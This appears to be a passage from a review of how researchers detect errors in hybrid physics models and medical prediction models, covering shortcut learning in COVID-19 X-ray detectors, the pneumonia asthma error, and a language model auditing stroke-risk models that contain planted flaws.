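Kuang and Lin built a hybrid model of a simulated pendulum driven by a motor. Its equation treats the pull of gravity as proportional to the pendulum's angle, which is accurate only for small swings. When the motor's torque follows a sine wave, the equation responds at the same frequency. The correction they added responds only at three times that frequency, five times and so on. Because the two responses share no frequencies, their product averages to zero.

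With a moderate torque, the correction cut the error on new inputs from 12.45% to 6.25%. Re-estimating the damping constant after subtracting the correction changed it by only 0.05%, so the constant had kept its meaning. With a torque two and a half times as large, the real pendulum swung over the top, which the equation cannot represent. The hybrid's error was 81.8%, compared with 88.8% for the equation alone. Kuang and Lin consider this failure a good thing, because an unrestricted network could have fitted the data and hidden the equation's flaw.

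The criteria do not guarantee such an obvious failure. In the drag example, the restricted correction meets both criteria, yet the model still predicts perfectly over the whole training range. The pendulum model failed visibly because its correction was too limited to describe a pendulum swinging in full circles. An engineer who relies on the criteria therefore has to check the size of the correction as well as the prediction error.

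They are also hard to apply. Kuang and Lin concede that general-purpose networks can hardly meet them, so each system needs a specially designed correction. Their proof covers sine-wave torques of one particular size, and they demonstrated the method on one simulated system.

### Telling a wrong equation from uninformative data

A wrong constant can come from a wrong equation, an experiment that contains too little information about the missing physics, or a network that has not finished training. These call for a new equation, a new experiment or more training, respectively. Fock designed a diagnostic to tell the three causes apart without knowing the true constant.

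The test case is simulated heat flow in which the temperature pattern is a sum of three waves, each fading at its own rate. The model wrongly assumes that all three share one rate. The best single rate is about 0.0070, 30% below the strongest wave's rate of 0.010, which is Fock's reference value. Yet the model's prediction error is only 1.36 times the measurement noise, and when the noise reaches 7% of the signal, the error is smaller than the noise. An engineer who checked only prediction accuracy would probably accept the model and report the wrong rate.

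The diagnostic first checks whether the errors left after fitting contain a pattern. It then compares two calculations of how tightly the data determine the rate, one from the curvature of the total error around the best value and the other from the squared slopes that the individual measurements contribute. For a correct model the two should agree, apart from chance. To decide how large a gap chance can produce, Fock generated 2,000 artificial datasets from the fitted model. In 30 repetitions with different random noise, the check flagged each of two wrong equations every time and the correct one once. On fresh data, it flagged the correct equation three times.

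Next comes a check on the experiment. The engineer names a richer equation, for example one that gives the third wave its own rate, and calculates how precisely the existing data could determine that rate:

*T* = (rate / its standard error)²

This does not require fitting the richer equation. In the original experiment *T* was about 2,160, so the data could determine the rate to within about 2%. When Fock made the third wave a hundred times fainter, *T* fell to 0.22, and the uncertainty was about twice the rate. The equation was wrong only about this faint wave, and the first check raised an alarm in 2 of 30 repetitions. The low *T* showed that the lack of an alarm was not evidence that the equation was right, and that the engineer needed a better experiment.

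The last check refits the model to separate periods of the data. If the equation is correct, the estimated constant should be the same each time, apart from noise. With the wrong equation, the estimated rate fell from 0.0093 in the first quarter of the experiment to 0.0066 in the last, for the same reason that *k* changed with the range of speeds in the drag example. This check raised an alarm in all 30 repetitions with the wrong equation and in 11 of 200 with the correct one.

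Unfinished training can look like a wrong equation. One network, which had the correct three-rate equation but whose training stopped before it reached the best fit, set off the first check in 30 of 200 runs. Fitting the same equation directly, without the large network, set off the check in 4 of 200 runs. If the network sets off the check and the direct fit does not, the likely remedy is more training.

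Fock tested the diagnostic on only one kind of heat-flow problem, with simulated data. When the equation left out a reaction that occurred in the real system, the first check usually detected the omission, but at one reaction strength it raised an alarm in only 2 of 30 cases. Comparing separate periods detected the omission in all 30. The first check becomes unreliable when noise exceeds 7% of the signal, and it raises false alarms if successive measurement errors are correlated. Simpler tests for patterns in the errors detected the wrong equation just as well, but they could not show whether the data were informative enough.

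Fock also tried to repair the wrong model by adding a learned correction. At a noise level of 2.9%, this reduced the error in the rate from about 30% to 16.5%. Giving each wave its own rate reduced it to 1.4%. When the noise was above about 14% of the signal, the correction increased the error. A flexible correction can also absorb the pattern that the first check detects, so engineers should probably run that check on the equation before adding a correction.

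### Hard-coded and learned terms in the Brusselator

Instead of correcting a doubtful equation, a developer can remove the doubtful term and let a network learn it. The Brusselator, a standard model of oscillating chemical reactions, is a convenient test. It follows the concentrations *u* and *v* of two substances:

∂*u*/∂*t* = *A* + *u*²*v* − (*B* + 1)*u* + *D*∇²*u*

∂*v*/∂*t* = *Bu* − *u*²*v* + *D*∇²*v*

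*A* and *B* are fixed concentrations of the supplied chemicals, and the terms with *D* describe diffusion. SciML's *Learning Nonlinear Reaction Dynamics in the 2D Brusselator PDE*, a software tutorial, replaces the nonlinear reaction term with a neural network and keeps the rest of the physical structure.

Vejandla, Joshi and colleagues compared hard-coding a physics term with learning it from data by training 270 models of the Brusselator with different amounts of data and noise (*The Encoding-Learning Tradeoff in Scientific Machine Learning*, 2026). Hard-coding incorrect physics raised the forecast error by up to 6,400 times, whereas learning the same term raised it by only 1.7 times. They conclude that hard-coding the wrong physics is far riskier than learning the term from data.

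A wrong reaction term can do so much damage because it can change the kind of behaviour the model predicts. In a well-stirred mixture with *A* = 1, the concentrations settle if *B* is below 2 and keep oscillating if it is above 2. A small mistake near that boundary can make the model predict a steady mixture when the real one oscillates.

An engineer with measurements of the mixture would notice that mistake at once. A model that hard-codes a wrong term could therefore be safer to develop than one that learns it slightly wrong, as long as someone compares its forecasts with measurements before relying on them. The abstract reports forecast errors but no test of whether a person or an automatic check would notice them. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the errors would be noticeable either. If the best model's error is 0.01%, an error 6,400 times as large is 64%, which is hard to miss.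 If it is 0.0001%, the larger error is 0.64%, which sensor noise could hide. The 6,400 ratio is also the worst case among many.

The advantage of an obvious error disappears if the developer keeps the wrong term and adds an unconstrained correction. The model could then be nearly as accurate as the one that learned the term, and its users would still see an equation they believed was right. The advantage also disappears when there is nothing to measure yet, as with a reactor that exists only as a design. The learned term is then the better choice on these figures, as long as the training data cover the reactor's operating conditions.

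### How often researchers demonstrate interpretability

The studies by Kuang and Lin and by Fock are unusual because they deliberately made an equation wrong and checked whether the error showed. Braun and colleagues found that studies of equipment monitoring very often claim that adding physics makes a model more interpretable, but that this is among their least supported claims. Several studies' only evidence is that the model contains physics. Others show that the network's internal representations form clearer clusters for different faults, but Braun and colleagues do not accept this as interpretability in a rigorous sense.

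Few of the 212 studies could isolate the effect of the physics, because only a minority compared the model with an identical one that lacked the physical part. Most used much simpler models for comparison. Hybrid models also lacked transparency. In most of them, a physical model calculates quantities such as a battery's internal resistance, and a trained black-box model uses them to make the final prediction. Only three studies, all on batteries, added a learned correction to an equation's output, a design that lets an engineer print and inspect the correction.

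None of the studies examined what happens if the physical assumptions gradually stop holding after installation. A growing correction is supposed to be useful in that situation, so the best argument for hybrid monitors is one that researchers in this field have not tested in service.

Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) survey 232 works in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*. They report that when a robot's equations omit friction or contact forces, learned corrections compensate only partly and make the physical constants harder to interpret. They find such failures often informative because they reveal which assumption no longer holds. But the evidence for interpretability is often qualitative, with no standard way to measure it. Most of the surveyed works infer from a model's structure that it is explainable, without testing whether its users can explain or debug its predictions.

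## Medicine: the asthma error and shortcuts in chest X-rays

In a well-known medical case, people found an error by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced written rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

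*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains where the rule came from. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The rule described the data correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

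The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers used logistic regression, a weighted sum of the patient's features, because they considered the networks too risky. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they were worried about similar errors that nobody had found, such as one that would arise if pregnant women had also received better care.

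### How an additive model shows the error

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. They fitted an additive model, a glass-box model that gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

Here *p* is the probability of death and *b* sets the average risk. The left side is the log-odds. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% risk and −2.2 means 10%, and adding 1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The curves can take any shape that fits the data. The most accurate version also had ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which people can read as heat maps.

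The age curve is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those 85 and over. If a patient's other terms add up to −2.2, the predicted risk is 7.9% at age 40 and 13.6% at age 85.

The asthma curve has only two points, and the one for patients with asthma is lower. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can see the mistake immediately. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had missed. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more intensive care, but had not confirmed it. The heart-rate curve looked strange because it gave the same risk for all rates from 40 to 120. No patient in the dataset had a rate in that range, because every normal heart rate was recorded as 0.

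### Editing the curve

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the model. A developer can delete the asthma curve, or redraw it with the help of medical experts so that asthma raises the predicted risk. As an invented example, suppose the curve subtracts 0.4 from the log-odds of a patient with asthma whose other terms add up to −2.2. The model then predicts a risk of 6.9%. Deleting the curve raises the prediction to 10%, and redrawing it to add 0.4 raises it to 14.2%.

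Deleting the asthma curve is easy because each curve averages zero over the training patients, so the average prediction stays about the same. But deletion treats asthma as harmless, which is still wrong. Redrawing the curve is better, but its correct height cannot be estimated from the data, because almost all the patients with both asthma and pneumonia received good care. A patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still look too safe until somebody also edited the lung disease curve.

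Caruana and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the edited model. It would probably score slightly worse on their test patients, who had received the same care as the training patients. Because the correct repair can lower the score on such a test, the hospital has to rely on medical judgement. Whether the curve is an error depends on what the model is used for. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care.

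### The cost in accuracy

The table gives each model's AUC (area under the curve) on two tasks. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died, or had to return to hospital, than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
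| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models were as accurate as the less readable ones. The table does not include the 1990s neural networks, but Caruana and colleagues say the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, which would put them level with the additive model with pairs. The researchers of the 1990s faced a harder choice, because on another of their datasets the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

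The additive model for the second task has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check one by one. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. With this method, a doctor could find an error like the asthma one only by looking at a patient it affected.

### Would a black box have revealed it?

Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern. Caruana's slides from a later talk (2017) say "probably", which fits the evidence better, since neither source reports a test. A developer could have tested for the pattern by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and checking whether the network's prediction fell. Doing this for all 46 features would have taken little effort, so a careful team could have found the error in a black box.

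But the team would have had to think of running the test, and its result would be harder to interpret. A network can combine features in any way, so asthma might lower the predicted risk for only some patients, and an average could hide this. In the additive model, the asthma curve and any pair terms that include asthma make up its whole effect on the prediction.

A readable model trained on the same data can point to problems the network may have learned, but it can miss others. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana says that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody knew, because the written rules did not include it.

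### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of the image

Doctors could spot the asthma error because asthma was a named input. The inputs to a chest X-ray network are pixels. In 2020, many teams trained such networks to detect COVID-19 and reported excellent results. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected an error and tested for it in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).

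Because COVID-19 was new, developers had often taken all their positive chest X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another (Allen School, 2021). A network could then score almost perfectly by recognising the collection, without learning anything about the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the published ones. The networks did well on unseen images from the same collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere.

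*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) gives more exact figures for two networks. One was trained on COVIDx, a public dataset assembled from several sources. The other was trained on images from one American health system, Henry Ford Health, which took them of COVID-positive and COVID-negative patients in the same hospitals during the same months. The table gives the AUCs of both networks.

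| Training images | Test images from the same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Several institutions (MIDRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A hospital that chose between them by their scores on familiar images would have picked the useless one.

### How researchers traced the shortcut

Testing on outside images detected the failure but did not explain it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a model's prediction. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted arrows, text or the corners of the image.

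Besides making the maps, the researchers trained other networks to make negative images look positive and the reverse, and the altered images usually fooled the detectors. They also swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative image, which showed that the detectors' performance depended on the markers. This is much stronger evidence than a map, because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result.

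The markers were only part of the cause. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, blacked out everything except the lungs and retrained four networks on a version of COVIDx. The networks did about as well as before on images from COVIDx and still did badly on Spanish ones. They concluded that the collections differed in their overall pixel values. In another test, they swapped the sources, so that positive images came from the source that had supplied the negative ones in training. In one version of this test, the networks found only 4–8% of the COVID-19 cases.

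Zhang and colleagues tested a more specific version of this explanation. They took 46,894 X-rays of healthy chests, changed the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the altered images from the others. Although these networks were not trained on any COVID-19 cases, they separated the positive from the negative images in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness, compared with about 0.5 on three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A developer can run this check before training a detector, but it finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

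The repair was to collect better data. Physics World reports that in DeGrave and colleagues' experiments, changing the data made a large difference and changing the network's design made little. The repaired detectors are much less impressive. Zhang and colleagues' repaired network scored 0.78, and Dhont and colleagues found that networks trained on the more reliable Spanish data missed at least 29% of cases.

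Newer models have the same problem, often because traces of treatment end up in the data, as in the asthma error. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), which studies shortcuts in the medical image model MedCLIP, describes a typical example. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain and may then miss untreated patients. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model, asked to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones, relied on pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

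### Heatmaps as a warning of individual errors

Saliency maps helped DeGrave and colleagues form a suspicion about a whole model. Developers also offer them to doctors as a safeguard for individual patients, expecting that a doctor will notice when the map highlights the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to catch errors this way. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and evaluated them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. About half to two thirds of the findings the networks reported were wrong.

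For each reported finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. Wrong findings usually had maps as plausible as those of correct ones. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one network, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule tuned at the training hospital made error detection worse in Hanoi. Keeping the more confident half of that network's findings in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

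Chapagai and colleagues also found an error that was easy to repair. At Stanford, the same network detected under 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs, compared with 42% at the training hospital. It still ranked the patients well, so the problem was the threshold for reporting a finding, which Stanford could reset using a sample of its own images. The neural weather models' forecasts of record heat had a similar fault.

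### Networks that predict named findings first

An additive model built directly on X-ray pixels would not be interpretable in practice. Even a small image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 brightness values, and the model would need a curve for each. Each curve could be plotted and read, but it would mean nothing to a radiologist, because the same pixel can show lung in one patient and rib in another. Some part of the system has to turn the pixels into named features first.

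A concept bottleneck model does this in two stages. A neural network first estimates whether the image shows certain named findings, such as an enlarged heart, and a simpler model then predicts the disease from those findings. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used 11 findings and six diagnoses, one of them "no relevant finding". A radiologist listed which diseases can cause which findings, and training set the strength of each link. The chance of a finding is

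1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of disease 1) × (1 − strength of disease 2) × …

The product covers only the diseases the patient has, and the leak is the chance that the finding appears when the patient has none of the diseases. Suppose the leak is 0.1, and pneumonia causes cloudy patches with strength 0.5 and cancer with strength 0.3. The chance of cloudy patches is then 10% with neither disease, 55% with pneumonia alone and 68.5% with both. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings.

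The readable model scored an AUC of 0.797, while a plain network that went straight from image to diagnosis scored 0.683. That gap may overstate the readable model's advantage. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a plain network reached 0.893 on images from the same public collection, although the labels and the selection of images differed.

Rafferty and colleagues also trained a version without the radiologist's list. It scored 0.763 and learned a false link, with a strength of 0.46, from a collapsed lung to an unremarkable X-ray. The error is easy to see, as with the asthma curve, and the list prevents it.

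The list does not explain the first stage, which is still a black box. If the network took a chest drain as a sign of disease around the lung, the second stage would turn the mistake into a plausible diagnosis. A radiologist who compared the named finding with the image might notice the mistake and would know which finding was wrong, but not that the drain had caused the error. Rafferty and colleagues have not yet tested the model on X-rays from another source, the kind of test that revealed the COVID-19 shortcuts.

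Repairing such a model is also harder than deleting a curve. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with models that discover or select their own concepts, mostly on everyday photographs. One model had to tell waterbirds from land birds and relied on backgrounds such as beach and forest. Its accuracy was 26% on the type of picture it classified worst. Six people deleted the concepts they considered irrelevant, and this accuracy fell to 14% on average. Ordinary retraining raised it to 33%, but the model picked up new background concepts, including water and bamboo. Retraining that also gave more weight to pictures with unusual backgrounds and altered some of the others raised it to 52%. The results varied widely between sessions, and for a second type of model, deletion alone helped slightly.

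A readable design does not prevent a loss of accuracy at new hospitals either. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested an interpretable network for mammograms on patients from two outside sources. The interpretable network and the black-box networks all became worse at classifying the edges of masses. The interpretable network still focused on the relevant parts of the mass, so its explanations did not reveal the decline.

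### A physics-informed model for heart alarms

Monitors in intensive care sound an alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous heart rhythm, but most of these alarms are false. A loose electrode or a patient's movement can produce a very similar electrical trace. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, trained a network to sort true alarms from false ones using the ten seconds before each alarm. During training, it also had to supply the settings for a simple simulation of the patient's blood pressure, which treats the arteries as an elastic reservoir:

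*C* d*P*/d*t* = *Q* − *P*/*R*

*P* is the pressure in the reservoir, *Q* the blood flowing in from the heart, *C* the elasticity of the arteries and *R* the resistance to the blood flowing out. The penalty grows with the gap between simulated and measured pressure, not with an equation residual. Because a loose electrode disturbs the electrical trace without changing the blood pressure, the penalty is meant to teach the network to ignore such disturbances.

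The network scored 85.1 on a scale that counts each missed true alarm five times, compared with 80.8 for a plain version. Much of the gain did not depend on the equation. A network trained on the same altered data that reconstructed the pressure without any physics scored 84.2, and the 0.9-point difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also report that the physics-informed network's heatmaps were more localised in 89.1% of cases. This figure covers only 128 true alarms and measures how tightly each map concentrates on a few moments. A map can concentrate tightly on the wrong moment, and in Chapagai and colleagues' X-rays a well-placed map was little guide to whether the finding was correct. For false alarms, which the network is supposed to remove, the only evidence is one illustrated case. The 89.1% figure therefore does not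 show that a nurse or an engineer could use the maps to diagnose an error.

The tests of faulty signals are more useful. The score fell by 1.3 points when the blood-pressure signal was missing and by 5.0 when random noise replaced it. For the pulse signal from a light sensor, it fell by 4.9 and 6.4 points. These figures come from one training run, but they are plausible because the network receives a note of which signals are missing, and in the noise test the note still marked the signal as present. Training with the pressure equation evidently did not teach the network to ignore a signal that made no physical sense.

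Staff also cannot use the equation to catch such a signal, because the developers remove the simulation after training. Keeping it would help little, because the gap between simulated and measured pressure shrank by only 2–3% during training, and a large gap would be normal even for a good signal. A separate check that marks noisy signals as missing would probably help more, because the network performs better without a signal than with a corrupted one.

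## Medicine: finding planted flaws in stroke-risk models

Querying a neural network with altered patient records might have exposed the asthma error as effectively as reading an additive model's curves did. Liu and Yang (2026) tested querying on four kinds of model in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and counted how often a language model found the flaw when it could ask only for predictions.

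### Eight models and 24 flawed copies

Liu and Yang trained the models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Each model takes 25 facts recorded when a patient joined the trial, such as age, blood pressure and loss of speech. One set predicts death within six months, and the other predicts death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang used patients who joined before April 1995 for training and the 7,686 who joined later for testing.

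For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model, like the one that showed the asthma error, and it builds its curves in steps from many small decision trees. The logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine are glass-box models, and the other two are black boxes. All of them ranked the later patients about equally well, with C statistics (another name for the AUC) from 0.789 to 0.794.

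Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each clean model by adding an error to its log-odds, the scale on which the additive model sums its curves. One copy underestimates risk for a group of patients, one reverses the effect of a known risk factor, and one has a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis.

Suppose the neural network that predicts death gives a 29% risk to a woman who has lost half her field of vision (hemianopia), has an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) and has a systolic blood pressure of 170. Without the irregular heartbeat, it would give her 18%. These risks are invented, but the flaws are the ones that Liu and Yang planted in this network.

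| Flaw | What they planted | Her risk in the flawed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Group predicted too low | 1.0 subtracted from the log-odds of women with hemianopia | 13% |
| Reversed risk factor | Atrial fibrillation lowers the risk | 11% |
| Implausible step | 1.0 added to the log-odds when systolic pressure is above 159 | 52% |

The reversal reflects the prediction about the value the model would give without the risk factor:

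flawed log-odds = 2 × (log-odds without the factor) − (log-odds with it)

Her log-odds are −0.9 with the irregular heartbeat and −1.5 without it, so the flawed copy gives −2.1. This flaw resembles the asthma error.

### Searching by queries alone

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could write code that sent invented patients to a model and received their log-odds, but it could not see the model's weights or curves, or any real patient's record. Its instructions were to describe the model and list problems of three named kinds, with no mention that anyone had planted a flaw. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions, which typically lasted 16 minutes.

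An auditor can easily find a reversed factor by querying the model about the same patients with and without atrial fibrillation and comparing the answers. To find a step, the auditor can raise the blood pressure a little at a time and look for a jump. A faulty group is harder to find because it depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose hemianopia on its own adds 0.5 to the log-odds and being female adds 0.1. A woman with hemianopia should then score about 0.6 higher than a man without it, but the flawed copy scores her 0.4 lower.

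A computer program judged the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first session. The rules required GPT-6 Astra to locate each flaw as well as detect it. For a reversal, it had to name the right input. For a step, it also had to give the direction of the jump and roughly the right cut-off. For a group, the patients it described and the patients affected had to overlap by at least half.

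### The flaws it found and the one it missed

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 sessions. The three sessions on each model always had the same outcome, so the sample is effectively 24 models, with the flaw found in 23. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

| Model | C statistic, death or dependency | C statistic, death | Planted flaws found | Problems reported per session |
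|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.794 | 5 of 6 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.794 | 0.794 | 6 of 6 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.792 | 6 of 6 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.789 | 6 of 6 | 4.1 |

The only miss was in a logistic regression, the simplest of the four models. Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in perceiving where things are, in the model that predicted death. They point out that this was the smallest reversal, but its size may not fully explain the miss. It changed the log-odds of affected patients by 0.58 on average. GPT-6 Astra found the reversal of atrial fibrillation in the neural network every time, though that changed them by only 0.63.

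GPT-6 Astra probably measured the reversed effect correctly, because the formulas it wrote for the logistic regressions matched the models' predictions almost exactly. But it may not have recognised the effect as an error. Doctors diagnose one severe type of stroke partly from visuospatial disorder, and that type of stroke is also an input to the models. When two inputs overlap like this, an ordinary regression can give one of them a small negative weight, so a reversed effect might not look suspicious. Nobody has tested this explanation.

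For someone who can easily query a model, the class of model made little difference to finding these flaws. Each class had only six flaws, though, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. If GPT-6 Astra had only a 70% chance of finding each flaw in one class, it would still find all six about 12% of the time.

Liu and Yang also found all 24 flaws without a language model, using a short program that also relied only on queries. It searched for groups defined by up to three conditions, checked a list of established risk factors for reversed effects, and looked for the largest jump along each continuous input. But Liu and Yang wrote the program knowing which kinds of flaw they had planted, whereas GPT-6 Astra received no search method or list of risk factors.

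### Too many reported problems

The model classes differed much more in how many other problems GPT-6 Astra reported. These differences follow the shape of the predictions. Boosted trees and boosting machines change their predictions in steps, and GPT-6 Astra reported the steps as problems. The differences do not follow readability, since GPT-6 Astra reported the most problems for the boosting machine, which is a glass-box model, and few for the neural network.

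Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the model, 655 (60%) failed. The check required an average effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Most of the failed reports, 412, described an effect that was in the model but below this threshold. Nearly all of these were steps, with a median size of 0.15, which would raise a patient's risk from 20% to about 22.5%. Another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of checkable reports, did not match anything the check could find in the model.

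A developer could sort the reports with a program like this one, since the check needs only more queries, not new patient data. The order of the reports also helps when there is a serious flaw, as GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful sessions. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, and in 11 of those sessions the check could not find the first problem listed. A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is faulty could waste time on a flaw that isn't there, or lose confidence in a sound model.

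### Whether access to the weights helps

Liu and Yang also let GPT-6 Astra see the weights of the two clean neural networks. With the weights, it wrote formulas that explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it used queries alone. These networks had no planted flaws, so the comparison doesn't test whether seeing the weights helps it find errors.

An earlier experiment by Liu and Yang (2026), reported in *Computation, not weight access*, did test whether GPT-6 Astra could find a planted error. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as could happen if families took dying patients home and nobody recorded the deaths. They then trained a small network on these records. With a calculator, GPT-6 Astra identified the affected group in all three sessions with the network's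 weights and all three without them. With the weights but no calculator, it found the group in at most two of three sessions and placed the age boundary at 70. Being able to compute many predictions evidently mattered more than having the weights.

Repairing this network was harder. Liu and Yang told GPT-6 Astra which group was affected and asked it to raise that group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. With the calculator, its edits to the weights raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5, but also shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A short script that was also given the affected group did slightly better.

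### Why the stroke test is easier than real life

In the stroke study, Liu and Yang added each flaw to a model's output, so none of the models had learned its flaw. An error added this way looks much the same from outside whatever the model's class. They also didn't let anyone look at the glass-box model's curves, which removed its main advantage. The equal scores show that queries work about equally well on all four classes. They don't show whether a doctor reading the boosting machine's curves would have found the flaws faster, or which class is most likely to learn an error.

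The flaws were also large, and all but one changed the predictions for at least 6% of patients. GPT-6 Astra knew which three kinds of problem to look for. With 25 named inputs there are only 300 possible pairs, so an auditor can check every one. The data came from a single public trial that researchers have analysed many times. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), memorised analyses can distort tests of this sort. Liu and Yang think memorisation matters more for the medical relationships GPT-6 Astra proposed than for the flaws it found.

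The test also didn't cover finding a flaw's cause. Researchers planted these flaws, whereas a natural one might come from a coding mistake, missing records or better care for some patients. Querying the model can't distinguish these causes, because its predictions would be the same in each case. If a stroke model gave a lower risk to patients with atrial fibrillation, an auditor could report that this contradicts medical knowledge, but someone who knew the hospitals would still have to find out why.

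The clean models give partial evidence about irregularities that nobody planted. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in them, such as two conditions together raising the risk more than expected. Liu and Yang tested each one on patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A simple statistical search of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang first discarded relationships that failed the same test on the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%.

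Most of what GPT-6 Astra flagged as surprising was therefore probably noise that the models had learned. Testing on later patients is a good way to catch noise, but it would not catch an error like the asthma one if hospitals treated those patients the same way as the earlier ones.

### Planted cues in images

Earlier researchers planted flaws in image models, with less encouraging results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that always showed birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could sort pictures of empty sky and forest with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps highlighted the backgrounds, but when 54 people used heatmaps to judge whether a model was ready for sale, they did not clearly reject one that relied on backgrounds. They rejected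 models with other faults, mainly because they saw wrong predictions.

The researchers in that experiment knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a flaw that nobody knows to look for. Among other tests, they added a hospital's tag to X-rays of children's hands from one age group, so that a network estimating bone age learned to use the tag. The heatmaps gave no clear sign of the flaw on X-rays without the tag. On X-rays with the tag, they often highlighted it even when the network was sound and ignored it. None of the explanation methods reliably revealed a network's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

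In a test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants who had not been warned about possible cues did not conclusively reject the flawed models, whichever type of explanation they used. Among those who had been warned, only people using a method that tests named concepts, such as "tag", rejected them. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues, so there is some disagreement about how general the problem is.

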